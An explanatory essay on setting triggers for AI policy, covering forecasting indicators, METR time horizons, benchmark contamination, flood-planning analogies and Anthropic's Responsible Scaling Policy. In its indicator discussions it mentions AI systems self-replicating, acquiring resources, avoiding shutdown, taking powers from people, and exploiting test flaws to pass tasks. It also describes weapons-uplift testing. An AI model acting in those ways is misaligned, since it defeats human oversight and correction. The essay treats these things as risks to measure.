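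Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if the event did or did not happen. The researchers used these estimates to calculate each event's "value of information", the expected change in a forecaster's belief from learning whether it happened. Unlike the ministry's value of information, this measure counts a change of belief even if it wouldn't affect any decision.

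McCaslin and colleagues compared the interview questions with the ten AI questions that had the most forecasters on two public forecasting platforms. Nine of the 13 interview questions they tested scored higher than all ten. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant.

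The ninefold advantage is over a very low score. McCaslin and colleagues express each score as a percentage of the maximum, which is how much a forecaster would learn from being told whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Source | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI systems take basic powers away from people | Interviews | 3.55% |
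| Revenue from deep learning | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Success in aligning superhuman AI | Platforms | 0.28% |
| A computer passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |

People on forecasting platforms choose questions that interest them, and nobody selected the popular ones for what they might reveal about extinction. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a question's popularity is a poor guide to how diagnostic it is, but weaker evidence that the interview questions are good. Only eight people judged them, often quickly, and they had to guess how they would react to events that had not happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking after 2030 whether forecasters change their views as they said they would.

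The measure also gives a low score to an event that would matter greatly but probably won't happen. The ministry should not drop such an event from its list for that reason. If watching for it takes almost no effort, as with a public report of an AI system copying itself out of a laboratory, even a small chance of seeing it may make it worth watching for.

The study also showed that people can disagree about whether an observation makes a scenario more or less likely. Its experts thought extinction would be more likely after AI systems had taken powers away from people. A reader objected that such a warning might frighten governments into action and so reduce the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had forecast each question. It added that a similar group in another of its projects had expected warnings involving many deaths or great damage to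 lower the risk, mostly for the reader's reason. An advisory team should therefore write down in advance which scenario each observation favours, and why. Otherwise the same event can make its members more confident in opposite conclusions.

That other project, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, recruited 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI, most of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts worried about it. Over eight weeks in 2023, the two groups read, debated and looked for near-term questions whose answers would change their views on existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent, though many participants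 gave reasons for the change that were unrelated to the debate.

One of the best questions Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether, by 2030, a group such as METR, which tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous, would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They calculated that, for the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48 on average, or by about 5 percent. In their illustration of one of the more informative questions, a sceptic who starts at 1 percent and thinks the event has a 20 percent chance of happening would move to 3.37 percent if it happened and 0.41 percent if it didn't.

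Each side understood the other's arguments and could summarise them well. The two sides expected similar things in the near term, and both put the chance of AI that outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100 at around 90 percent. But the median worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Progress in many AI capabilities and near-term economic effects, which dominate public discussion, were weak tests of the disagreement, so they would belong among the indicators to strike out of the analysts' table.

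The ministry has an easier problem, because it wants to know the pace of research over the next year or so and can observe research directly. Its indicator may well deserve a larger update than any of these. Still, an adviser who claims that one reading will move the minister from 0.20 to 0.52 should expect to defend that claim. In looking back on the debate, the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledged that its questions were presumably not independent and that it did not know how strongly they were correlated. So nobody can add up the small expected changes from several questions to get a large one.

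### AI indicators in use

Sarma and colleagues offer a ready-made list for governments, in which they tie each indicator to a dispute that it could help to settle.

| Domain | What to watch | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Scores on tests that reward generalisation over memory | Whether current methods can achieve genuine reasoning |
| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks automated; new research directions that AI contributes | Whether AI could speed up its own development |
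| Economic use | Productivity, and adoption beyond pilot projects | How far economic change lags behind capability |
| Spending on computing | Cost of training runs, and whether capability keeps rising with it | Whether returns diminish at extreme scale |
| National security | Results of evaluations by the appropriate agencies | When knowledge becomes operational ability |

Linking indicators to disputes improves on an undirected list because it forces planners to say what each reading is for. However, Sarma and colleagues do not say how probable any reading would be under each position, so their table has no likelihood ratios. This omission soon mattered for the table's reasoning row.

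RAND researchers wrote in early 2026 that the best models matched human experts on some tests that resist memorisation but remained well below expert level on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles meant to require abstract reasoning on unfamiliar problems. Another chapter of their report lists ARC-AGI-2 scores of roughly 85 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think and roughly 70 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, as of 20 February 2026. Those scores seem inconsistent with "well below expert level", so the table with that assessment may have been out of date when RAND published it.

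FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI maintains, was also difficult to interpret in its first months, because a score means little until one knows who ran the test and on which model. The best models solved under 2 percent of the problems when Epoch AI introduced the test in late 2024. That December, OpenAI announced a score of about 25 percent for its o3 model, but the version of o3 released the following spring scored about 10 percent when Epoch AI tested it. OpenAI had tested a different version, so the gap doesn't show that its figure was wrong.

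After the ARC-AGI-2 scores came out, anyone who had cited that test as evidence that models were stuck well below expert level had to find other evidence. But the scores did not resolve the dispute to which Sarma and colleagues had linked the test. A model might do well on ARC-AGI-2 because it reasons better in general or because its developers have become good at that kind of puzzle, and Sarma and colleagues say they cannot tell which. They also had not named a score that would count as genuine reasoning, so either side could accept the new results without changing its position.

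For the ministry, a quick rise in scores on such a test is evidence against slow progress, but weaker evidence for distinguishing steady progress from rapid. Once scores approach 100 percent, the test is almost useless for telling the scenarios apart, because the next strong model will score about equally well in all of them and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. This happened to MMLU, a broad test of expert knowledge. GPT-3 scored about 43 percent in 2020, GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and many later models clustered in the high 80s. Tests often saturate in less than two years, so a plan meant to last longer needs a replacement for each test before it saturates.

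Contamination weakens a test even while scores still have room to rise. If the questions or close copies of them were in a model's training data, the model can score well by recall. Sarma and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options on MMLU 57 percent of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the questions. Contamination therefore makes a high score more probable even if progress is slow. Keeping the questions secret helps only if the developers do not have them. OpenAI funded FrontierMath's development and had access to most of its problems and solutions, and the contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's score. This doesn't show that OpenAI misused the problems, but a government should want its test questions held by someone other than the developers.

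The ministry's own indicator has a different weakness, because most information about the automation of AI research comes from the companies doing it, which hold the relevant records and have reasons to emphasise how much AI contributes. Even honest reports may be wrong. In a METR trial that Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20 percent faster when they had been 19 percent slower. The tools were those of early 2025, so the result is little evidence of what AI can do now, but there is no obvious reason to think people have become better at judging their own speed.

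The advisers can calculate how relying on the laboratory's own report changes their estimate. Suppose a laboratory short of one half would still claim to have reached it one time in five. The probability of hearing the claim becomes 0.24 under slow progress, 0.44 under steady progress and 0.92 under rapid progress. After the claim, the probability of rapid progress is 0.39 rather than 0.52. A small inspection team costs little compared with the losses that difference could cause.

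An independent measurement can still be ambiguous. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Sarma and colleagues think it may be more informative than ordinary tests, and cite research finding that it doubled about every seven months from 2019. But the value can depend heavily on the scoring rule. Suppose a model sometimes completes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test. A tester might get a horizon of 10 hours by counting those runs as failures, 70 hours by leaving them out and 240 hours by counting them as successes.

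In this invented case the highest value is 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings. At seven months per doubling, that is over two and a half years of progress. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) estimated a faster rate since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, and at that rate the gap is still more than a year of progress. A choice about scoring can therefore change the reading by more than the progress the ministry would expect between two annual budgets.

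The choice of scoring rule affects a sign that Sarma and colleagues suggest watching for, AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own. The model in the example falls short of two working weeks (80 hours) under two of the scoring rules and far exceeds that under the third. But in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, are unreliable with its current tasks. Those tasks therefore cannot show whether a model is ready for a project of several weeks under any scoring rule.

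Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals rather than trusting one. This works to the extent that the signals fail for different reasons. Three public tests with answers on the internet share a flaw, as do three laboratories' reports about themselves. The ministry would do better to pair its inspectors' count of AI-led projects with a secret test run by an outside body and the time between successive major models.

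The advisers can also tighten the wording of the main indicator. "AI leads half of a laboratory's AI research" could mean half the projects, half the computing power or half the ideas that ended up in a product, and a developer will choose whichever suits it. A usable version might be:

> Each quarter, the ministry's team randomly selects 100 of a developer's completed research projects. A project counts as AI-led if no person chose its question, designed its experiments or corrected its course. The team applies the same rule every quarter and, if the rule has to change, reports figures under both the old and new rules.

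With 100 projects and a true share near one half, chance alone can move even this count by about ten in either direction, so a reading of 54 could come from a true share somewhat below half. The ministry has to allow for that error when it decides at what reading to act.

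## Triggers: when an observation should change the course

The minister needs to know how many AI-led projects should make her act. If she waits for a high count, she will be more certain that progress is rapid, but she will have less time to build the licensing regime. Flood-defence planners face the same trade-off with rising seas, and their method starts from the point at which a defence fails.

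### Working backwards from failure

The method, called adaptive pathways, treats a plan as a series of measures, each of which will eventually stop being good enough. Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, describe how it works in the Delta Programme, the Dutch national plan against floods and drought. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

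1. Work out the conditions under which the present measure would no longer meet its objectives.
2. Estimate how soon those conditions could arrive.
3. Subtract the time it takes to prepare and build the next measure, which gives the last safe date for a decision.
4. Choose a signpost and a value that it should reach before that date. This value is the trigger.
5. Choose a weaker and earlier signal at which to begin studies and consultations, without committing to build.

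Coastal scientists have put numbers on these steps for six places in New Zealand. They counted storm tides, the high water levels that tides and storms produce together. Their illustrative point of failure was five storm tides in ten years, each as high as one that now has a 1 percent chance in any year. A town that could survive one such flood in a century might not survive one every two years.

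| Stage | Storm tide that counts (its chance in a year today) | Number in ten years | Median start of that ten-year period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early signal | 18% | 5 | 2030 |
| Trigger | 5% | 5 | 2043 |
| Point of failure | 1% | 5 | 2054 |

As the sea rises, all these floods become more frequent, and the smaller ones reach five in a decade first. Planners can therefore count minor floods as an early warning of major ones. If each year has an independent 18 percent chance of a minor flood, chance alone would produce this signal in only about one decade in fifty without any rise in the sea.

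The scientists had about 80 percent confidence that the early signal would come before the point of failure, but only about 50 percent confidence that the trigger would. They could have chosen a more cautious trigger, but it might have gone off decades before anyone needed to move. The values also don't transfer to other coasts. In Zanzibar, where tides rather than storms produce the highest water, rare floods are only slightly higher than common ones. A small rise in sea level makes the rare floods frequent, so the New Zealand trigger would leave too little time.

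The choice of signpost affects the timing too. According to Haasnoot and colleagues, signposts close to the cause of the problem, such as global sea level, often change earlier and are less noisy. Flood damage shows up later and is noisier, but it may convince decision-makers more because it is what they want to prevent. The ministry could count AI-led projects or AI accidents. The project count would give an earlier signal, but a sceptical finance minister would find it easier to dismiss.

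### The probability at which acting pays

The ministry's threshold of 0.25 is the cost of the licensing regime, 10, divided by the loss it would prevent, 40. In general, a measure that costs C and would prevent a loss of L is worth taking when the probability of the danger is above C ÷ L. At the advisers' 0.2 for rapid progress, building the regime now costs 10, while never building it has an expected loss of 8 (0.2 × 40). The minister can also wait a year to see whether AI comes to lead half of a laboratory's research, and build only if it does. The advisers' probabilities for that event give the following result for waiting.

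| Outcome | Probability | What the ministry bears | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event seen, progress rapid | 0.180 | Cost of building, 10 | 1.80 |
| Event seen, progress slow or steady | 0.165 | Cost of building, 10 | 1.65 |
| Event not seen, progress rapid | 0.020 | Full loss, 40 | 0.80 |
| Event not seen, progress slow or steady | 0.635 | Nothing | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 4.25 |

Waiting cuts the expected loss from 8 to 4.25, so the value of information is 3.75. The ministry could reasonably spend up to that amount on inspectors.

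This assumes that a regime begun after the event still prevents the whole loss. If it starts too late to prevent more than half, the ministry bears a further 20 in the first row of the table. This raises the expected loss from waiting by 3.6 to 7.85, hardly better than the 8 from never building. If the late regime would prevent less than about 48 percent of the loss, it isn't worth building even after the event, and the signpost has no value.

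For someone more worried about rapid progress, the risk of responding too late can be a reason to build now. Take a colleague who gives rapid progress a probability of 0.3 and scales down the other two scenarios in proportion. Her expected loss from waiting is 5.3 if the response comes in time and 10.7 if it prevents only half the loss. Her loss from building now is 10, so she should wait only if the response will come in time.

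The threshold depends on the 10 and the 40, which the ministry has to guess. Sarma and colleagues point out that failing to prepare causes vivid harm that people can trace to its source. The harm from premature regulation is more diffuse, such as compliance costs that favour large companies over start-ups, or research that nobody begins. The ministry's figure of 10 is therefore probably too low if it covers only the budget for the regime. If the true figure is 16, the threshold rises to 0.4.

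### Lead time when the signpost grows exponentially

The New Zealand planners have about eleven years between trigger and failure. The ministry has much less time, and its signposts may move faster as the danger gets closer. To see how much this matters, suppose the advisers switch to METR's time horizon as their signpost and judge that the danger begins at tasks of 167 human hours, about a month of full-time work. They can then calculate where the trigger belongs:

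trigger = 167 hours ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

If the regime takes 12 months to build and the horizon doubles every four months, it doubles three times during construction. The ministry therefore has to start when the horizon reaches 167 ÷ 8, or about 21 hours. The table gives the trigger for other doubling times. It also covers a ministry that has already drafted its law and has seven months of work left, and one that loses three months to measurement or debate before it starts.

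| Doubling time | 7 months of work left | 12 months | 12 months plus 3 months' delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 84 hours | 51 hours | 38 hours |
| 4 months | 50 hours | 21 hours | 12 hours |
| 89 days | 32 hours | 10 hours | 5 hours |

A three-month delay is realistic. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a typical evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, and warns that it may publish results long after it begins measuring and may skip some models.

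The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196.5 days since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The fastest rate might not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) took up a sizable share of computing budgets. However, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's update of 20 November 2026 found some capabilities still improving exponentially. The article gives a doubling time of four months for the earlier chart.

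Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length above 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Past progress may have been fast partly because of this easier range, in which case a trigger that relies on the past pace would come too early.

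Errors in the horizon itself may matter more than errors in its growth rate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete METR's tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the doubling time is four months, changing it by up to 10 percent moves the ministry's trigger from 21 hours to between 17 and 25 hours. A 2.3-fold error in the horizon could put the right trigger anywhere from 9 to 48 hours.

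Until November, METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a ministry with a trigger of 21 or 51 hours would not have known when a model reached it. A 10-hour trigger was measurable, but METR had already estimated in May that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of 16 hours or more. If the 89-day doubling time and the advisers' danger level were both right, the ministry was already late.

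The November update includes tasks that take people far longer, which should make higher triggers usable. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), the METR team behind the update, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A ministry that relies on the horizon will probably have to fund harder tasks or accept a trigger well below the level it worries about.

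Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such triggers would go off too early. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, which suggest that models handle much shorter tasks in real work than on METR's tests. He says the horizon for OpenAI's internal work, measured at an 80 percent success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. METR itself warns that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. This is a good reason to pair the horizon with a signpost from real laboratories, such as the ministry's count of projects, but a weaker reason to put off cheap preparations. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing security policies on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous capability is far worse than building a way to detect it before it is needed.

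### False alarms and misses

Israel made both kinds of error within six months. In the spring of 1973, its leaders received reports that Egypt would attack in mid-May. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, prepared the army for war, although Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, doubted that war was coming. No attack came, so the preparations looked like a waste and Zeira looked right.

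On 5 October, the head of military intelligence again thought war extremely unlikely. Elazar nevertheless put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, as INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* recounts. At 3:50 the next morning, Prime Minister Golda Meir learned that a highly placed source expected Egypt and Syria to attack that evening. Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* records that the source put the chance at 99 percent. The attack began at 1:50 that afternoon, ten hours after Meir received the warning.

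Few warnings are that strong, but this one left too little time for the reserves to reach the front. Elazar later admitted that the war would have looked different if Israel had called them up 24 or 48 hours earlier, according to JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*. His alert on 5 October was a sensible response to a small probability because it cost little. Calling up the reserves was expensive, which was a reason to wait for better evidence, but it was also slow, which made waiting risky. *Interlude*, an account of the army's state of alert, also reports a fear that full mobilisation would lead to escalation. Anyone setting a trigger for such a measure has to account for the chance that the measure itself will provoke the attack.

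The false alarm in May may have contributed to the miss in October. The CIA's *Anticipating Strategic-Level Surprise* (2013) lists the fear of crying wolf among the reasons analysts are reluctant to warn. Some discounting after May was reasonable, since a report of an attack that never comes is evidence that such reports are less reliable than they seemed. But one false alarm is only weak evidence of that, and it didn't make an attack any less damaging.

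Even a sound threshold normally produces false alarms. If the ministry acts whenever the probability of rapid progress reaches 0.25, as many as three in four of its alarms will be false, even if its advisers' probabilities are perfect. The advisers should explain this to the minister before the first alarm, because the same explanation will sound like an excuse afterwards.

The ministry can reduce false alarms by raising its trigger, but it will then miss more cases of rapid progress. Suppose the probability that AI comes to lead a third of a laboratory's research within a year is 0.2 under slow progress, 0.6 under steady progress and 0.98 under rapid progress. For two thirds of the research, suppose the probabilities are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.6.

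| Trigger | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of a miss | Expected loss if every response is in time | Expected loss if higher triggers leave less time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.36 | 0.004 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| One half | 0.17 | 0.02 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Two thirds | 0.05 | 0.08 | 4.9 | 8.0 |

If there is always time to respond, one half is the best of these triggers. The last column assumes that responding at one third prevents the whole loss, responding at one half prevents half of it, and responding at two thirds is too late to be worthwhile. A trigger of one third is then clearly best, even though it produces more than twice as many false alarms as a trigger of one half. People arguing about whether a signpost is reliable enough often leave out how much less of the loss a later response prevents.

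Sampling also adds error. If the true share is one half, a random sample of 100 projects will contain fewer than 50 AI-led ones about 46 percent of the time. The ministry would do better to check in two stages. If the first count is 42 or more, its inspectors could sample another 300 projects within a month. If the true share is one half, the first count would trigger this second check about 96 percent of the time. The combined sample would cut the likely error from about ten percentage points to five.

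### Reconsidering the plan or acting on it

So far the minister's response has been fixed in advance. Sarma and colleagues prefer concrete triggers that make people reconsider, because a sound plan may become inadequate if progress speeds up. They give two examples: AI systems that can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would mean that planners had to revise assumptions that depend on advanced AI being far away.

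Yet in a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues advise against treating their indicators as "trip wires" that would set off responses automatically. AI systems have passed professional examinations and beaten tests that their designers expected to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues attribute this partly to three difficulties: the right threshold is hard to specify in advance, people dispute its significance once a system crosses it, and the best response depends on circumstances they could not foresee. They think indicators are useful for structuring continuing assessment and giving people a shared vocabulary.

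The two passages are compatible, since being obliged to revisit an assumption doesn't commit anyone to a particular response. The history is weak evidence against trip wires, though. Governments did little when a model passed a professional examination, but they had not agreed on a response beforehand, so this doesn't show whether they would have kept to one. The difficulty of specifying a threshold is a better objection. The ministry's own rule for AI-led projects shows that even a carefully worded threshold can rely on a measure that stops matching the danger.

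Sarma and colleagues also accept that some responses should follow capabilities closely. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it. So they want governments to evaluate models before release, and note that the companies' safety frameworks rest on the same logic. But they also want officials to ask whether a capability helps attackers more than defenders outside the laboratory, which requires judgment as well as a test score.

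The Delta Programme offers an example of a reassessment trigger. When its experts saw signs that the sea might rise faster than their scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research but did not change its building schedule. That was reasonable for defences that last many decades. With AI, the review can use up the lead time. If the ministry spends three months deliberating and the horizon doubles every four months, it has to lower its trigger from 21 hours to 12.

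An action trigger makes most sense if the first steps are easy to reverse, or if the response takes so long that there is no time for a new debate. A reassessment trigger is better if a mistaken response would do a lot of harm and people are likely to disagree about what the reading means. The ministry could also combine the two. Once the count passes one half, its staff would start building the regime within 30 days unless the minister gave written reasons not to. She could still respond to unforeseen circumstances, but indecision alone would no longer delay the regime.

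### Whether RAND's examples have already happened

People should be able to agree on whether a trigger has gone off. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by late 2025, Anthropic had reported that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without help and build an app similar to the messaging service Slack. METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so 30 hours of Claude's work could equal several weeks of a programmer's. If so, AI had met RAND's condition for software projects before RAND published it in 2026.

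However, this was a single demonstration, reported by the company itself. If "can complete" means succeeding on most projects of that length, the evidence is much weaker. METR's results for GPT-5 show how much the wording matters. On tasks near its time horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Real projects are even harder because they involve other people and goals that nobody can score automatically. Naam's data suggest that AI cannot yet complete most projects that take several weeks.

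The best evidence on the automation of research comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main results. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, measured on the company's own index of test scores (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, though this estimate is very uncertain.

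A simple model converts that speed into a share of research. Suppose research is a sequence of equally long tasks, and AI does a share s of them instantly. Research then runs 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast, so automating half the tasks would double the speed. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration, it speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7, which corresponds to automating 42 percent of the tasks. The ends of the confidence interval give 29 and 59 percent, so it is unclear whether the condition of one half is met.

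But AI could produce the same speed-up by helping people with every task and automating none of them. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there is mostly AI-assisted rather than fully autonomous. In informal polls, some estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which would imply 92 percent automation in the simple model. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Its November tests also suggest that important parts of research still need people. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful.

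The ministry doesn't count a project as AI-led if a person steered it, so fewer than half of Anthropic's projects would probably qualify, and the action trigger would not be met. But the ministry feared automated research because it could make progress rapid, and Anthropic's models were already improving at nearly twice their earlier pace. The advisers had not considered that AI could speed up research this much while people still led most projects.

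They should therefore add the pace of progress as a second signpost. METR thinks Anthropic's true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and its index covers tasks that are easy to check, so the estimate is too uncertain to justify building a licensing regime automatically, but it is good enough to trigger a reassessment. Calling the advisers together costs very little, so by the C ÷ L rule even a small probability that the plan is wrong justifies a meeting.

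## What happened when AI triggers were written down

The ministry's triggers are invented, but AI companies have published real ones since 2023, and several have been met or nearly met. Their record is the nearest thing to a test of conditional strategy in AI. It covers only a few episodes at two companies, which wrote the triggers, took most of the measurements and paid for the response.

### A tripwire for weapons advice

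Holden Karnofsky, who worked on if-then commitments with METR in 2023, argued for them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By his definition, such a commitment also requires the developer to delay a model if the promised safeguards are not ready. He thought people who disagree about AI could accept the same commitment. Someone who expects dangerous models soon would expect safeguards soon, while a sceptic would expect the developer to do little more than run some tests. The two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate could both have signed such a commitment without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

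Karnofsky calls the capability that sets off the commitment a tripwire. In his example, the person seeking help has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in weapons. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer must then ensure that even determined users reliably fail to get such advice. It must also secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that terrorists are very unlikely to be able to steal them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the model's training to refuse such requests. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

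It is much harder to find out whether a model has reached the tripwire. Karnofsky describes four kinds of test, from the most informative to the most practical:

1. Ask novices to build a real weapon with the model's help, and compare them with a group that has only textbooks and search engines. Nobody can run this experiment.
2. Give people similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that doesn't spread between humans. This is slow and expensive.
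3. Have a human expert play the part of the model and advise novices over a chat channel. The transcripts show where advice helps most, and researchers can turn them into quick tests.
4. Ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

Most testing in 2024 was of the fourth kind, which gives a clear result only when the model does badly. A model that can't answer the questions is probably a poor weapons adviser, but one that can might be too. Karnofsky therefore suggested a buffer, so that developers would act when tests showed the tripwire was near.

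He described all this as experimenting and prototyping, and said that many of the tests and safeguards could look ill-conceived in another year or two. He warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He thought that in about two years regulators might be able to base rules on the commitments that had proved practical.

### Anthropic's third safety level

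Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model would need ASL-3 safeguards if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, with biological weapons as the first concern. The company would then have to protect the model's weights from non-government attackers, make theft expensive even for governments, and take strong measures against misuse.

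Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the relevant models in May 2025 without having established that any of them had crossed the threshold. When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it explained that its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

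So Anthropic made the judgment itself and chose the cautious option. It built classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for weapons-related content. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to misuse without the policy. The work needed help from many teams busy with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a common goal. He is less sure that the work deserved so much effort. Staff also disagreed about whether the security standard covered theft by skilled employees with authorised access to the weights.

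This is the strongest evidence on record for written triggers, although it comes mostly from people who wrote or ran the policy. It also fits the C ÷ L rule, because Anthropic says ASL-3 came at a reasonable cost, so a modest probability of danger was enough to justify it.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

The third version of the policy appeared on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, compare it with the earlier text.

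| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment, subject to an escape clause | No pledge to pause; the company explains its decision to proceed in a Risk Report |
| Protection of weights from governments | A requirement at higher levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Threshold for automated research | Two: a model that could do an entry-level remote researcher's whole job, and one that could dramatically speed up progress | One: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
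| Response to automated research | At the lower threshold, a case that the risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in a public Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| Chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | At least ASL-3 safeguards, whatever competitors do |

The earlier pledge was weaker than many people believed. In the first version, Anthropic could relax its safeguards only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could relax them if any competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle, although Anthropic let people think otherwise.

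When Anthropic made the change, it had not declared that any model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, but its leaders thought there was a reasonable probability that one would within two years. The company gave three reasons for not waiting: the thresholds had proved ambiguous, American politics had turned against regulation, and the higher levels called for safeguards that one company could hardly provide alone. It considered defining those levels so that it could comply easily, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

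Karnofsky led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. He says the main reason was that Anthropic had based its requirements on what would make the risk low, without asking whether it could meet them. He does not mainly attribute the change to a rise in the danger or a sudden loss of hope for regulation. ASL-3 had been ambitious but within reach, at least for misuse. The next levels seemed to require protection from state-backed hackers, and he saw no way to achieve that in time without stopping development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic. Staff could try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope, but they had no target to focus their work.

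He also felt strong pressure to find that models fell short of a higher threshold. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one, it would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, he thought, do the public little good. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls. He also didn't expect a pause by one company to warn others of the danger. A company may go a long time without being able to show that its models are safe or convince anyone that they are dangerous. If it paused during that time, he expected it to look deluded while competitors raised more money.

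These arguments are consistent with Karnofsky's 2024 warning about voluntary promises. They are harder to reconcile with his definition of an if-then commitment, which included delaying a model until its safeguards were ready. He now says that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of the main goals, and that he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version had he known how hard it would be to revise. The threat of a pause could still have motivated people to work on safeguards, but only as long as they believed the company might carry it out.

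Critics reply that a promise to pause matters only when keeping it requires a sacrifice, so withdrawing it at that point defeats its purpose. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed the change among the company's troubling decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with his own list, including delaying its Mythos model, filtering biology requests aggressively and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These decisions did involve sacrifices, as thezvi agrees, but Anthropic made them case by case, so they are little evidence of whether it would make a sacrifice to keep a promise from years earlier.

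Williams and Freund, giving their own views in a piece for the Centre for the Governance of AI, at first opposed Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. If it had kept the pledge and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to argue that its models added little to the danger, even when they added a lot. They preferred an open withdrawal with more disclosure, and they welcomed Risk Reports that also cover some models the company uses only internally.

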